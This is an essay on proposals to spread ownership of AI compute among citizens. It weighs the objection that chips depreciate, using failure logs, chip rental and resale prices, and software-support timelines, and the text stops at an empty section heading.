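# Hardware depreciation and the renewal of distributed compute ownership

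## The proposal to spread ownership of compute, and the objection that it decays

Distributed compute ownership is a proposal to spread the hardware that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on among many citizens, so that no ruler or company controls all of it. Its supporters want it as a political safeguard for a time when AI does much of the work that people do now. One objection is that the hardware depreciates. Newer chips overtake it within a few years, the world's total stock keeps growing, and people who received hardware once may not have the money to replace it.

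### Compute and the chips that supply it

*Compute* here means both the capacity to do the calculations that train and run AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Lawfare uses the word more broadly, to cover the services and infrastructure behind any computation, but notes that in discussions of AI it often refers to the specialised chips in data centres.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using a huge quantity of examples. Running the model means combining them with the user's text to produce the next small piece of text, then repeating the process for each piece after that. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on each other's results, so a suitable machine can do them at the same time. An *accelerator*, or AI chip, is a processor for this kind of parallel arithmetic.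 Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

Chips from different makers and years differ greatly in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses the *H100-equivalent*, which is the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that would match a given chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The unit is rough because, as Epoch warns, two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently on a real task.

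### Why ownership might matter politically

Rulers have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and police, and people whose work a government needs can strike, desert, emigrate or work slowly. If machines came to do that work, people would lose this leverage along with their jobs.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) make the economic half of this argument carefully in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They observe that human labour is naturally dispersed, because everyone has exactly one brain and nobody can accumulate more, whereas capital has no such limit. They cite American Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. In their model, production needs both physical capital and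 thinking, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. As long as some essential part of the thinking requires people, people keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of it, thinking is no longer scarce, because anyone with an idle machine can load another copy of the software. Compute and robots then become the bottleneck, and their share of income approaches 100%.

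Growiec and colleagues say plainly that this has not happened yet. They also write about income and its distribution, not power. Even if the owners of hardware receive the income, it takes a further argument to show that they can restrain a ruler, and there are two quite different arguments for this.

One argument is that if the state's AI systems ran partly on chips owned by millions of citizens, those citizens could withdraw them, much as strikers withdraw their labour. This works only if losing the chips would hurt the ruler, so it depends on the citizens' *compute share*, the fraction of the world's (or the country's) compute that they hold. The other argument is about independence. People with their own compute could get legal advice, check official claims, run a newspaper or organise an opposition without asking permission from whoever owns the data centres. For this purpose, the hardware's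 absolute capacity matters more than its share of the total, except where the two sides compete directly, as in attacking and defending computer networks. The objection from decay does not apply equally to both arguments.

A ruler needs more than compute, since replacing soldiers also takes robots, and both robots and chips need electricity. But compute has properties that make it well suited to being divided up. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, describes it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that an authority can find it, keep others away from it and count it. These properties also make it easy to take away. The paper treats enclosure as the normal outcome for such a resource and pooling as the exception.

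### The proposal and its published relatives

There is no founding document for distributed compute ownership. There are several neighbouring ideas, which differ over what people would actually receive.

The earliest detailed proposal is *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (Zhu, 2023). Yue Zhu, a legal scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, proposed giving everyone in the world free access to a set amount of computing power for AI research and development. The proposal is modeled on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Zhu asked for a service that works on mobile phones, that children and the elderly can use, and that stays up to date. Large cloud companies would supply the main infrastructure, and Zhu thought they would benefit because some users would later buy commercial products.

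Under this scheme, people would have access to computing power but own none of the hardware, so the cloud companies would have to replace worn or outdated machines. The promise to keep up with the state of the art covers data, models, benchmarks and governance tools, but the quantity of computing power is "set", and Zhu gives no rule for raising it as the world's total rises. Users would always have current software, but their share of the world's computing power might still shrink.

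Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, floated a similar idea in May 2024 under the name "universal basic compute". He had earlier backed an experiment in cash payments, which according to TechSpot gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. On the All-In podcast, he wondered whether everybody might instead get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

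TechSpot notes that Altman went into no further detail. A slice of GPT-7's compute could mean certain chips, a number of hours on whatever chips OpenAI uses, or a percentage of the company's capacity. An owner of certain chips would be left with old hardware when GPT-8 arrives, whereas a percentage of capacity would grow with the company. The right to resell raises another problem. Growiec and colleagues, writing about universal basic *capital* (a right for everyone to a share of capital income), insist that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, since otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. If slices were tradable, poor owners could sell theirs to rich ones in the first month.

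Altman's view has since shifted, and in 2026 he expressed a preference for collective ownership, which could be of compute or of company shares. The choice between them matters because a company can use its revenue to replace old chips, while someone who owns only a chip has no such source of renewal built into the asset. Other 2026 plans propose shares directly. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require a one-time transfer of half the stock of leading AI firms to a public fund, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Altman has also described an arrangement without collective ownership. He told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that people would buy AI by the meter, as they buy water or electricity, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*. Customers could get all the AI they need this way and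 still have no say over the company supplying it. Yet by August, Altman was warning that a handful of companies or people might end up in control of the technology, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

The claim that dispersed hardware limits power appears most bluntly in opinion pieces. The founders of Gonka, a network that pools GPUs from independent owners, wrote in Fortune (2026) that such networks put "a ceiling on the power any single actor can extract", though they have a commercial interest in saying so. International Business Times' *Centralized Compute Will Not Scale* argues for a mesh of everyday devices owned by citizens, which it says would be harder to censor. Neither piece measures how much dispersed compute a check on power would require, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

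### Who owns compute now, and how much there is

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Companies with data centres on this scale are usually called *hyperscalers*. The exact percentages are uncertain because the estimate relies on a record of chip purchases that does not capture every owner. Still, any plan to spread ownership widely would have to work against a recent trend towards more concentrated ownership.

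Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The figure counts chips sold or delivered, so it may include some that owners have since switched off, and the total has risen since then. Divided equally among some 8.2 billion people, it comes to one H100-equivalent for every 550 people, or a little over two and a half minutes of use per person each day. Epoch estimates that all these chips together would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. That is a little more than one watt per person worldwide. If the five hyperscalers kept their chips and only the rest were distributed, about 1,900 people would share each H100-equivalent.

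Most holders would therefore own only a fraction of a chip, which is too little to bargain with. A village or a trade union that pooled its members' fractions might have enough to make withholding it matter, but whoever ran the pool would become a new point of control. Distributing compute within a single rich country would give each person a larger share but leave out everyone elsewhere.

### Three things a citizen might hold

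"Owning compute" can mean at least three things, and the objection from decay does not hit them equally.

A citizen might keep a machine at home or in a building run by a local association, where no distant company can lock them out. However, the owner pays the whole *running cost* (electricity, cooling, space, repair and administration) and must also pay for a replacement. The owner still needs a model to run on the machine. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) calls computing on local devices necessary for sovereignty but insufficient, because the models come from upstream developers. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Keeping the machine locally also doesn't protect it from an opponent able to destroy it. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes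 Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had described several possible endgames to his staff, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs".

A second possibility is for a citizen to hold title to a machine in someone else's data centre. The operator runs the chip and rents it out, and the citizen collects part of the *rental price*, which is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. Title divides easily into fractions, and professionals do the maintenance, but the chip ages just as it would at home. The operator also controls the chip, so an owner who wanted to withdraw it in a political crisis would need the operator to obey or a court to compel it.

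A citizen might instead hold a claim on a yearly amount of compute, to be supplied on whatever hardware the provider has at the time. Zhu's scheme is of this type, and Altman's slice may be. Because the claim isn't tied to a particular chip, the holder doesn't lose out as chips age, and the provider has to buy the new hardware. But the claim is only a promise, so its value depends on the power to enforce it. The holder's share of the world's compute will also shrink as the total grows if the claim is for a set amount, such as a hundred chip-hours a year, rather than a fixed percentage of the total.

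### The objection in steps

The objection concerns a *one-time distribution*, meaning a single transfer of hardware, or of title to it, with no provision for replacing the hardware later.

1. Chip makers keep bringing out better accelerators, so any given chip soon falls behind the *frontier*, the most capable hardware in use at the time.
2. Companies and governments keep buying, so the world's total compute grows.
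3. A holding of fixed size therefore carries less and less weight. If the total doubles and a group of citizens buys nothing, its tenth becomes a twentieth. This is *dilution*, and it happens even if the group's own chips lose none of their speed or value.
4. Only *renewal*, the purchase of new hardware as the old wears out or falls behind, would keep up the holding, and most of the owners cannot afford to go on buying.
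5. After some years the citizens hold too little for anyone to need their consent, and the check on power lapses.

Nobody appears to have published these steps as a single argument. They come from separate literatures, most of them unrelated to citizens' ownership.

Investors have argued over the first step because they want to know whether big technology companies spread the purchase cost of their chips over too many years. The yearly charge by which a company writes off what it paid is called *accounting depreciation*. *On GPU Depreciation*, a post on the market blog ornncompute, describes alarmed sceptics who consider five-year schedules barely plausible. It also cites an Economist estimate that server lives of one or two years could take $2 trillion to $4 trillion off the market value of the big technology companies. The pace of decay has therefore had plenty of scrutiny, though from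 people with a financial interest in the answer. Epoch's sales data give a plainer sign of turnover. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 and H200 in new sales, and one Blackwell chip, the B300, now makes up most of the AI compute that Nvidia sells.

The closest published reasoning for the third step is about cash. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and the same arithmetic applies to a fixed stock of chips. They add that a right to a share of all capital income avoids this problem because it grows with the capital stock. This reasoning counts against one-time gifts of hardware, but not against distributed ownership in general.

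The fourth step has less support than it first appears to. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and calls access to frontier-scale compute increasingly scarce. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by a researcher who works on AI safety, contrasts the present with the 1970s, when hobbyists could hope that big computers would give way to small, cheap ones. AI systems have instead moved into ever larger data centres that few can afford. These are good reasons to think that citizens will not train their own frontier models, but they don't show that someone who owns one chip, or a fraction of one, cannot replace it. That depends on how much the chip earns over its life and the price of the next one, and an owner who sets aside the rent the chip earns may need no other income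 to replace it.

The fifth step is political, and how far it follows depends on the kind of check people had in mind. Dilution defeats the strike, because a ruler can ignore the withdrawal of a hundredth of the country's compute. It does much less harm to a newspaper or opposition party that runs an adequate model on its own machines, provided those machines still work and an adequate model still fits on them.

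The first step is also ambiguous. A chip that has fallen behind still calculates as fast as it did when it was new. It has lost value because something better exists, which is *obsolescence* rather than wear. The loss shows up as *economic depreciation*, the fall in what a buyer would pay for the chip, which reflects the fall in what its owner can earn with it. An owner may still have good reason to run such a chip for years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the running cost, and above all on how much more work a newer chip would do with the same electricity and space.

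## Why an AI chip stops being worth running

An owner may stop using a chip because it breaks, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, or because its maker no longer writes software for it. These causes affect a company with a hundred thousand chips and a household with one to different degrees.

### How often chips break

One of the most detailed public records of accelerators in service comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 Nvidia A100s (a 2020 design) and 608 H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 895 days of error logs from the A100s and 146 days from the H100s. Over those periods, the operators replaced four A100s, which would no longer start up, and two H100s, whose memory had faults that the chips' own repair mechanism could not fix.

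The yearly replacement rate is the number of dead chips replaced, divided by the number of chips times the years of observation. Four A100s were replaced in about 1,099 chip-years, a rate of 0.36 per cent a year, and two H100s in 243 chip-years, a rate of 0.82 per cent. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 3 per cent, so the figures do not show that the newer chip is more fragile. After five years, 98 chips in 100 would still work at a yearly rate of 0.36 per cent, and 86 at a rate of 3 per cent.

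Errors were far more common than replacements. The logs list 14,821 serious errors for the A100s and 1,821 for the H100s. On average, each A100 had one about every 27 days. Restarting the chip or the machine around it clears most of them. When a row of memory cells goes bad, for example, the chip switches to one of up to 512 spare rows at the next reset. One such repair took an H100 machine out of service for 19 hours. Cui and colleagues estimate that the A100 machines were available 99.4 per cent of the time, so each lost about nine minutes a day.

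Delta's chips ran under mild conditions in some respects. Liquid cooling kept the A100s at an average of 40°C, and they were busy only about half the time. The operators had also tested the system hard before opening it to users, and errors were about ten times as frequent during testing as afterward. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that most of the severe memory faults on the older chips occurred during testing and affected only a handful of those chips. A citizen who receives a new chip gets no such screening unless the distributor does it first.

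The bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of data on older chips. Error rates showed no clear trend during normal service, but the observation stopped after two and a half years, so we can't use it to determine whether failures increase in a chip's fifth or eighth year.

### Where the three-year lifespan comes from

Some reported failure rates are much higher. Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, attributes 148 of them to faults in the GPUs or their links and 72 to the GPUs' memory, and estimates an annual failure rate of around 9 per cent. That rate follows if each of those 220 interruptions destroyed a different GPU, since 220 out of 16,384 is 1.3 per cent in 54 days, or about 9 per cent in a year.

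An interruption stops a job but doesn't necessarily destroy a chip. The chips in a training run work in step, so one fault halts all of them, and the operators can often restart with the same chip. One chip can also cause several interruptions. At Delta, GPU errors ended 3,359 jobs while the operators replaced six chips. If each of those job failures had destroyed a chip, Delta would have replaced every chip an average of two and a half times a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the jobs failed after a type of error that buggy user programs can also cause. Meta's 9 per cent is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of chips that fail each year. Even at that rate, three-quarters of the chips would survive three years.

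The more famous claim is that data-centre GPUs last one to two years under typical load, and three at the most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to a tweet in which Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor, quoted an anonymous "GenAI principal architect" at Google. Shilov repeated the claim in Tom's Hardware but warned that he could not verify the architect's identity. He found the claim plausible because these chips give off 700 watts or more. TrendForce (2024) also repeated it with a warning. Later coverage tended to omit the warnings. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, for example, assumes a life of "three years or less" and calculates how many hundreds of thousands of GPUs a data centre would use up.

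A Google spokesperson called the remarks inaccurate and said the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards", according to GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*. Google rents GPUs to customers, so it has a reason to deny that they wear out in two years. But nobody has produced data for the original claim, and the Delta record is evidence against it. IntuitionLabs, which tracks used-GPU prices, noted in the third quarter of 2026 that no authoritative public figure for total service life exists.

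One interviewee in the GIXtools article thought that the real danger to a chip was switching it on and off, because heating and cooling strain its connections. Cui and colleagues mention the same mechanism as one cause of an error in which the computer loses contact with the GPU, though they logged only ten such errors on the A100s. A family that runs its chip in the evenings would heat and cool it far more often than a data centre that never turns it off.

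### How fast newer chips improve

If chips rarely break in their first years, the objection depends mostly on obsolescence. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200, from its Blackwell generation, in 2024, and it scheduled the next generation, Rubin, for 2026. Compute Law Blog puts the usual interval between generations at 18 to 24 months and says that operators now refresh AI clusters every 18 to 36 months, compared with five to seven years for traditional servers.

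Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of machine-learning hardware found that calculations per dollar improved by about 30 per cent a year and calculations per watt by about 40 per cent. At those rates, after five years a dollar spent on new hardware buys 3.7 times as much calculation, and a watt delivers 5.4 times as much. Particular chips can fall well short of the trend. Goedecke writes in his post that Nvidia's B100 "supposedly" draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. That would be 2.5 times as much work per watt over four years, an improvement of about 26 per cent a year.

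An AI chip doesn't have to be scrapped when a newer one replaces it. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a six-year working life: two years training large models, two answering users' requests in real time, and two on batch jobs, where nobody is waiting for the answer. The analysts offer this framework in support of long depreciation schedules, but their reasoning is sound. A chip that is too slow for frontier training in its third year can still do other work that customers will pay for.

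### The shutdown rule

An owner gains by running a chip as long as the rent it earns exceeds its *running cost*. The purchase price does not affect this decision, because switching the chip off does not recover the money.

An A100, a six-year-old design, rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour as of September 2026. Asking prices vary widely by provider, and Hashrate Index, an industry publication, lists $1.29 to $3.43. If the chip costs about $0.40 an hour to run, the owner clears $0.62 to $1.18 for each hour rented at the September range. If that cost continues while the chip is idle, the owner breaks even by renting it 39 per cent of the time at $1.02 an hour or 25 per cent at $1.58.

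Newer chips make an A100 not worth running by lowering the rent it can earn. Customers won't pay more for an hour of A100 time than the same work would cost on a newer machine. But the newer machine's rent has to cover its purchase price and the A100's doesn't, so equipment that nobody would buy new can stay in use for years. If a new chip does five times as much work per hour, it must rent for less than $2.00 an hour to undercut an A100 whose owner will accept $0.40.

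How long an A100 stays worth running depends on how fast rents fall. If they follow Epoch's 30 per cent yearly gain in calculations per dollar, the rent for a fixed amount of work drops by 23 per cent a year. The A100's rent then reaches $0.40 after 3.6 years from the lower starting price or 5.2 years from the higher one. The owner would switch it off in 2030 or 2031, when the design is ten or eleven years old. Actual rents have not followed such a smooth path, and a repair bill could lead the owner to switch it off sooner.

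Bitcoin mining is the harshest example of the rule. The network pays out a set number of new coins, which miners share in proportion to their calculating speed, so each faster machine that joins reduces the income of the others. DSHR's Blog (2025) describes a graph by Paul Butler of how quickly the coin output of mining hardware fell. When miners first adopted GPUs, the machines stopped producing after about five quarters. Recent machines, with chips designed only for mining, last about four years. AI chips have an advantage because demand for AI calculation is not fixed. If it grows each year, new chips can be added without taking work from old ones.

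### When electricity is the limit

The rule above assumes that the owner can install a new chip while keeping the old one, which isn't possible in a data centre that already uses all its available electricity. There, the old chip is worth running only if it earns more from its share of the power than a new chip would after subtracting the new chip's purchase price.

In Goedecke's comparison, one B100 uses as much electricity as two A100s. The table assumes the lower A100 rent, a B100 rent proportional to the work done, and the same running cost for the same electricity.

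| Per hour | Two A100s | One B100 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done (A100 = 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Rent | $2.04 | $5.10 |
| Running cost | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Left over, before paying for new hardware | $1.24 | $4.30 |

Replacing the A100s with a B100 brings in an extra $3.06 an hour, or about $80,000 over three years of continuous rental. That is the most an owner should pay for the B100 and its installation. For comparison, Hashrate Index puts retail prices for the H100 at $25,000 and up. Interest and idle hours would reduce the gain, but on these numbers replacing the A100s is worthwhile, even though they still earn two and a half times what they cost to run. An operator with spare electricity would keep them and buy the B100 as well.

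A household with a spare socket is like an operator with electricity to spare. An ordinary socket can supply more power than an A100 and its computer need, and the price of a B100 stops the household from adding one. It should therefore use the more lenient rule, and can sensibly keep a chip that a crowded data centre would throw out. Even the 400-watt A100 uses only about 12 cents' worth of electricity an hour at a household price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of a data centre's $0.40 goes on things like cooling, space and staff, some of which a household gets free or does without.

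The household also can't promise customers the reliability of a data centre, so it will probably earn less rent or none. Whether to keep running the chip then depends on whether it is worth 12 cents an hour to the family itself. Many data-centre chips are also mounted on boards that only fit special servers. A village that pools several hundred chips needs more than 100 kilowatts and a commercial connection, so it may run into the same limit as the companies.

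Citizens who own chips in someone else's building are in a worse position. The operator is short of electricity, so it will want the space back as soon as a newer chip would earn more there. Unless the contract guarantees the old chip its place, the owner could lose a machine that still works and makes a profit.

### A model in which falling behind speeds up decay

So far the old chip has lost value at a rate set by progress in general. Some economists suspect that decay accelerates as an asset falls further behind the leader. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build this into a formula for the yearly rate at which AI capital loses value:

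depreciation = δ₀ + δ₁ × g + δ₂ × gap

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear, set at 8 per cent, and g is the yearly growth of the technological frontier, set at 10 per cent. The multiplier δ₁ is about 2.8 and depends on how readily customers switch to a better product and on how many firms compete. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the firm's own, so it is zero for the leader. Its multiplier, δ₂, is 0.6.

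With these values, a leader that stops investing loses about 36 per cent of its capital's value a year. The paper gives a baseline of 23 per cent, which does not match its parameters. A firm whose rival is twice as capable has a gap of 0.69, which adds another 42 percentage points to the annual loss. In one simulation, Zhang and Zhang gave one of four equal firms a permanent boost to its research investment. The other three kept improving their products, but the value of an extra unit of their capability fell almost to zero within five years, and the boosted firm took nearly the whole market.

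The key assumption in Zhang and Zhang's model suits AI models, which are the capital it describes, much better than it suits chips. If it held for chips, the objection to one-time distribution would be very strong. Each customer in their market picks a single supplier, and a clearly inferior AI model loses the customer altogether because two mediocre answers don't add up to a good one. But two slow chips can often do the work of a fast one, so when work divides into separate pieces, an owner can offer a slow chip at a proportionate discount and still find customers.

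The A100 is a fair test of the formula. If the frontier grows at Epoch's 30 per cent, the formula has even a chip with no gap losing value at more than 90 per cent a year. At that rate, a six-year-old chip two generations behind could hardly still rent for two and a half to four times its running cost, as the A100 does. The formula would be more accurate where work can't be split, for instance when a model is too large for the old chips' memory and the links between them are too slow. It also resembles the case of a data centre short of electricity, where a large enough gap justifies replacing a chip that still makes money.

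### When the software stops

A working chip with cheap electricity can still become useless because of its software. To run a model, the chip needs a driver, which lets the operating system use it, and libraries that turn the model's arithmetic into instructions for its design. Nvidia supplies these for its own chips, mostly under the name CUDA.

CUDA 12, released in December 2022, dropped support for the K80, launched in 2014, and the rest of its generation. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the generations of the P100 (2016) and the V100 (2017). Each chip therefore got new releases for eight or nine years after its launch. If Nvidia keeps to that interval, it will drop support for the A100 in 2028 or 2029, somewhat before the chip's rent would fall to its running cost in the calculation above.

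The large clouds have withdrawn these chips at similar ages. Microsoft retired the K80 and P100 machines on its Azure service in September 2023 and its standard V100 machines in September 2025, between seven and nine years after the chips' launches. Individual chips served for less time because Microsoft installed them some time after launch, but it still sold time on each model for far longer than three years.

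After Nvidia ends support for a chip, programs built with the older libraries still run, so the owner of a K80 can use the same models as before. But software for new models increasingly requires newer libraries, and Nvidia eventually stops fixing security flaws in the driver. Volunteers can adapt some of the code, but the driver is largely Nvidia's own code.

When Nvidia stops supporting a generation of chips, households are hit hardest, because a data centre short of electricity will usually have replaced the chips by then. The loss of support affects every owner of that generation at once, however widely the chips are spread, whereas hardware faults disable chips one at a time and a pool of owners can absorb the loss.

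## What rental and resale prices show

If accelerators soon become useless, people should pay far less for old ones than for new ones. The business press often assumes that accelerators do become useless quickly. Fortune (2026) compares buying GPUs to restocking a supermarket rather than building a factory that lasts for decades. But the same article reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders that the chips and servers in its cloud business last five to six years. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "value" to mean several things.

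### Four values of one chip

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates four ways to value a chip:

- *Historical cost* is what the owner paid for it.
- *Value in use* is what it will earn for its present owner over the rest of its life, with later income counted at a discount.
- *Exit value* is what a buyer would pay for it today.
- *Replacement value* is what it would cost today to buy the same amount of useful work, perhaps from fewer and newer chips.

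Historical cost means little to a citizen who got the chip free. A family that runs a model at home cares about value in use, which can stay high even when nobody would buy the chip. Someone who holds title to a chip in a distant data centre cares about exit value, because the chip brings in only rent and the proceeds of an eventual sale. Either owner could also put the exit value towards a new chip, so it bears most directly on the objection. A fall in replacement value lowers the old chip's resale price, but it also lets the owner restore the lost capacity more cheaply.

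The resale value of AI chips is hard to measure. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, points out that the market for used AI chips is thin and that a shortage or a glut can make any single price misleading. Rents are easier to find, but a chip that rents for a lot this month will still sell for little if buyers expect rents to collapse.

### Second-hand prices

The best evidence for rapid depreciation comes from Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a 128-chip cluster entirely from used parts and collected eBay prices for two Nvidia chips. The V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory fell 99.4 per cent, from $10,000 in May 2018 to $60 in March 2026 when bought in bulk. They take May 2018 as the V100's launch date, although Nvidia had announced the design a year earlier. The A100 with 40 gigabytes fell 84.2 per cent, from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026.

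They fitted a curve called a stretched exponential to each chip's prices:

P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since launch. τ (tau) is the age in months at which the price has dropped to about 37 per cent of P₀. The exponent β (beta) sets how the rate of loss changes with age. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage of its remaining value every month, but when β is greater than 1, that percentage rises as the chip ages. Cao and colleagues found τ = 48.3 months and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66 for the A100. On its curve, the V100 loses about 3 per cent of its remaining value a month at the age of three and about 9 per cent a month at the age of six. It falls to half its launch price after three and a half years and to a tenth after five years and eight months. The A100 takes four years and nine months to lose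 half.

These curves neither support nor refute the claim that a chip is nearly worthless after three years. Bulk prices don't exist while the big data centres are still using a chip, so the observations start three or four years after launch, and the early part of each curve is a guess that starts from the launch price. The later part can also be wrong, since the V100 curve implies a price of about $715 in May 2024, when the team paid $215 a chip. At least for bulk buyers, the V100 had lost 98 per cent of its value within six years of launch, sooner than the formula predicts.

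For the A100, the curve probably errs in the other direction and gives too low a price. Extended to November 2026, it predicts that the chip will sell for about $600. An owner who clears 62 cents an hour, the low end of the range in the previous section, would earn that back in six weeks of continuous rental. Few owners would sell a working, installed A100 at that price. A loose chip might sell for that little, because its buyer still has to find a server, a building and customers.

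Memory also makes a large difference to resale prices. Elsewhere in the same paper, a used A100 costs $5,800, three times the price on the curve. The higher figure is probably for the 80-gigabyte version, which can hold larger models. A used H100 cost $18,500, or nearly 60 per cent of the roughly $32,000 that a new one cost in 2024.

The used processors, memory and boards around the chips roughly doubled in price between 2024 and March 2026. The 128-chip cluster cost $32,000 to build in 2024, and an identical one would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. The V100s accounted for about $25,000 of the first total but under $8,000 of the second, which leaves about $7,000 and over $14,000 for the other parts. A citizen who keeps an old machine running may pay more to replace a failed memory module than to replace the accelerator.

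### Rents from 2020 to 2025

In November 2020, Amazon began renting out machines with eight A100s for $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per chip. By 17 December 2025, the average A100 rent was $1.35 an hour, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data quoted in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a large cloud provider's list price and the second is a market average. The difference amounts to a fall of about 20 per cent a year, close to the 23 per cent implied by Epoch's trend in calculations per dollar.

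The H100's fall looks much larger. According to the Princeton post, its rent dropped 70 per cent, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50. But the $8 price dates from the height of the 2023 shortage, and most GPUs are rented under private contracts of six months or longer. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about those contracts each month. The table uses the price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index averages prices across the cloud market, with the largest clouds weighted most heavily. The last column gives the range of the middle half of prices for one-year contracts.

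| H100, dollars per hour | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | 2.10–2.70 |

Customers on one-year contracts always paid far less than $8. The midpoint of their price range fell 44 per cent, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. That is about 21 per cent a year, almost the same rate as the A100's. At this rate a chip's rent halves in three years and falls by two-thirds in five. The owner's profit falls faster than the rent because the running cost doesn't fall with it.

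### The rebound of 2026

Rents then rose, and by March 2026 the price of a one-year H100 contract had reached $2.35, almost 40 per cent above its October low, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and some H100 renewals ran to 2028. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) had none left.

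The composite index in the table barely moved over the same months because providers rarely change their posted hourly prices. When demand jumps, they run out of chips first and raise prices later, so the posted prices did not show the start of the shortage.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rebound partly to demand. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more computing power than a chatbot answering questions. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter, largely because of its coding tools, and image and video generators added to the demand for computing power. Many companies were also running open-weight models on rented chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model does a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn, which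 publishes an index of compute prices, argues that this demand keeps older GPUs useful.

Supply also tightened. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators postponed or cancelled new data centres. The AI laboratories renewed their leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. Renters who feared they would not find replacements held on to capacity, which made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis helps arrange some of these deals and sells data about them, so it gains from excitement about the market, but other trackers found the same trend.

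The trackers disagree on the size of the increase. Silicon Data's price for the H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August, according to the Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?"). Its price for the B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, or roughly 15 per cent, while Ornn's data show the B200 up 120 per cent over the year to the autumn. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, used Ornn's data to show the H200 up 160 per cent, the H100 up 35 per cent and even the A100 above its January level. Silicon Data and Ornn differ so much on the B200 that they are clearly sampling different parts of the market. The H100's rise of between a third and a half is better established than the others because three separate trackers found a similar increase.

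Posted prices caught up in the autumn. Nebius, a newer cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The H100 design was already four years old, but the new price was higher than the hourly rate Amazon charged for an A100 in 2020, when that chip was new.

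### Two forecasts of collapse

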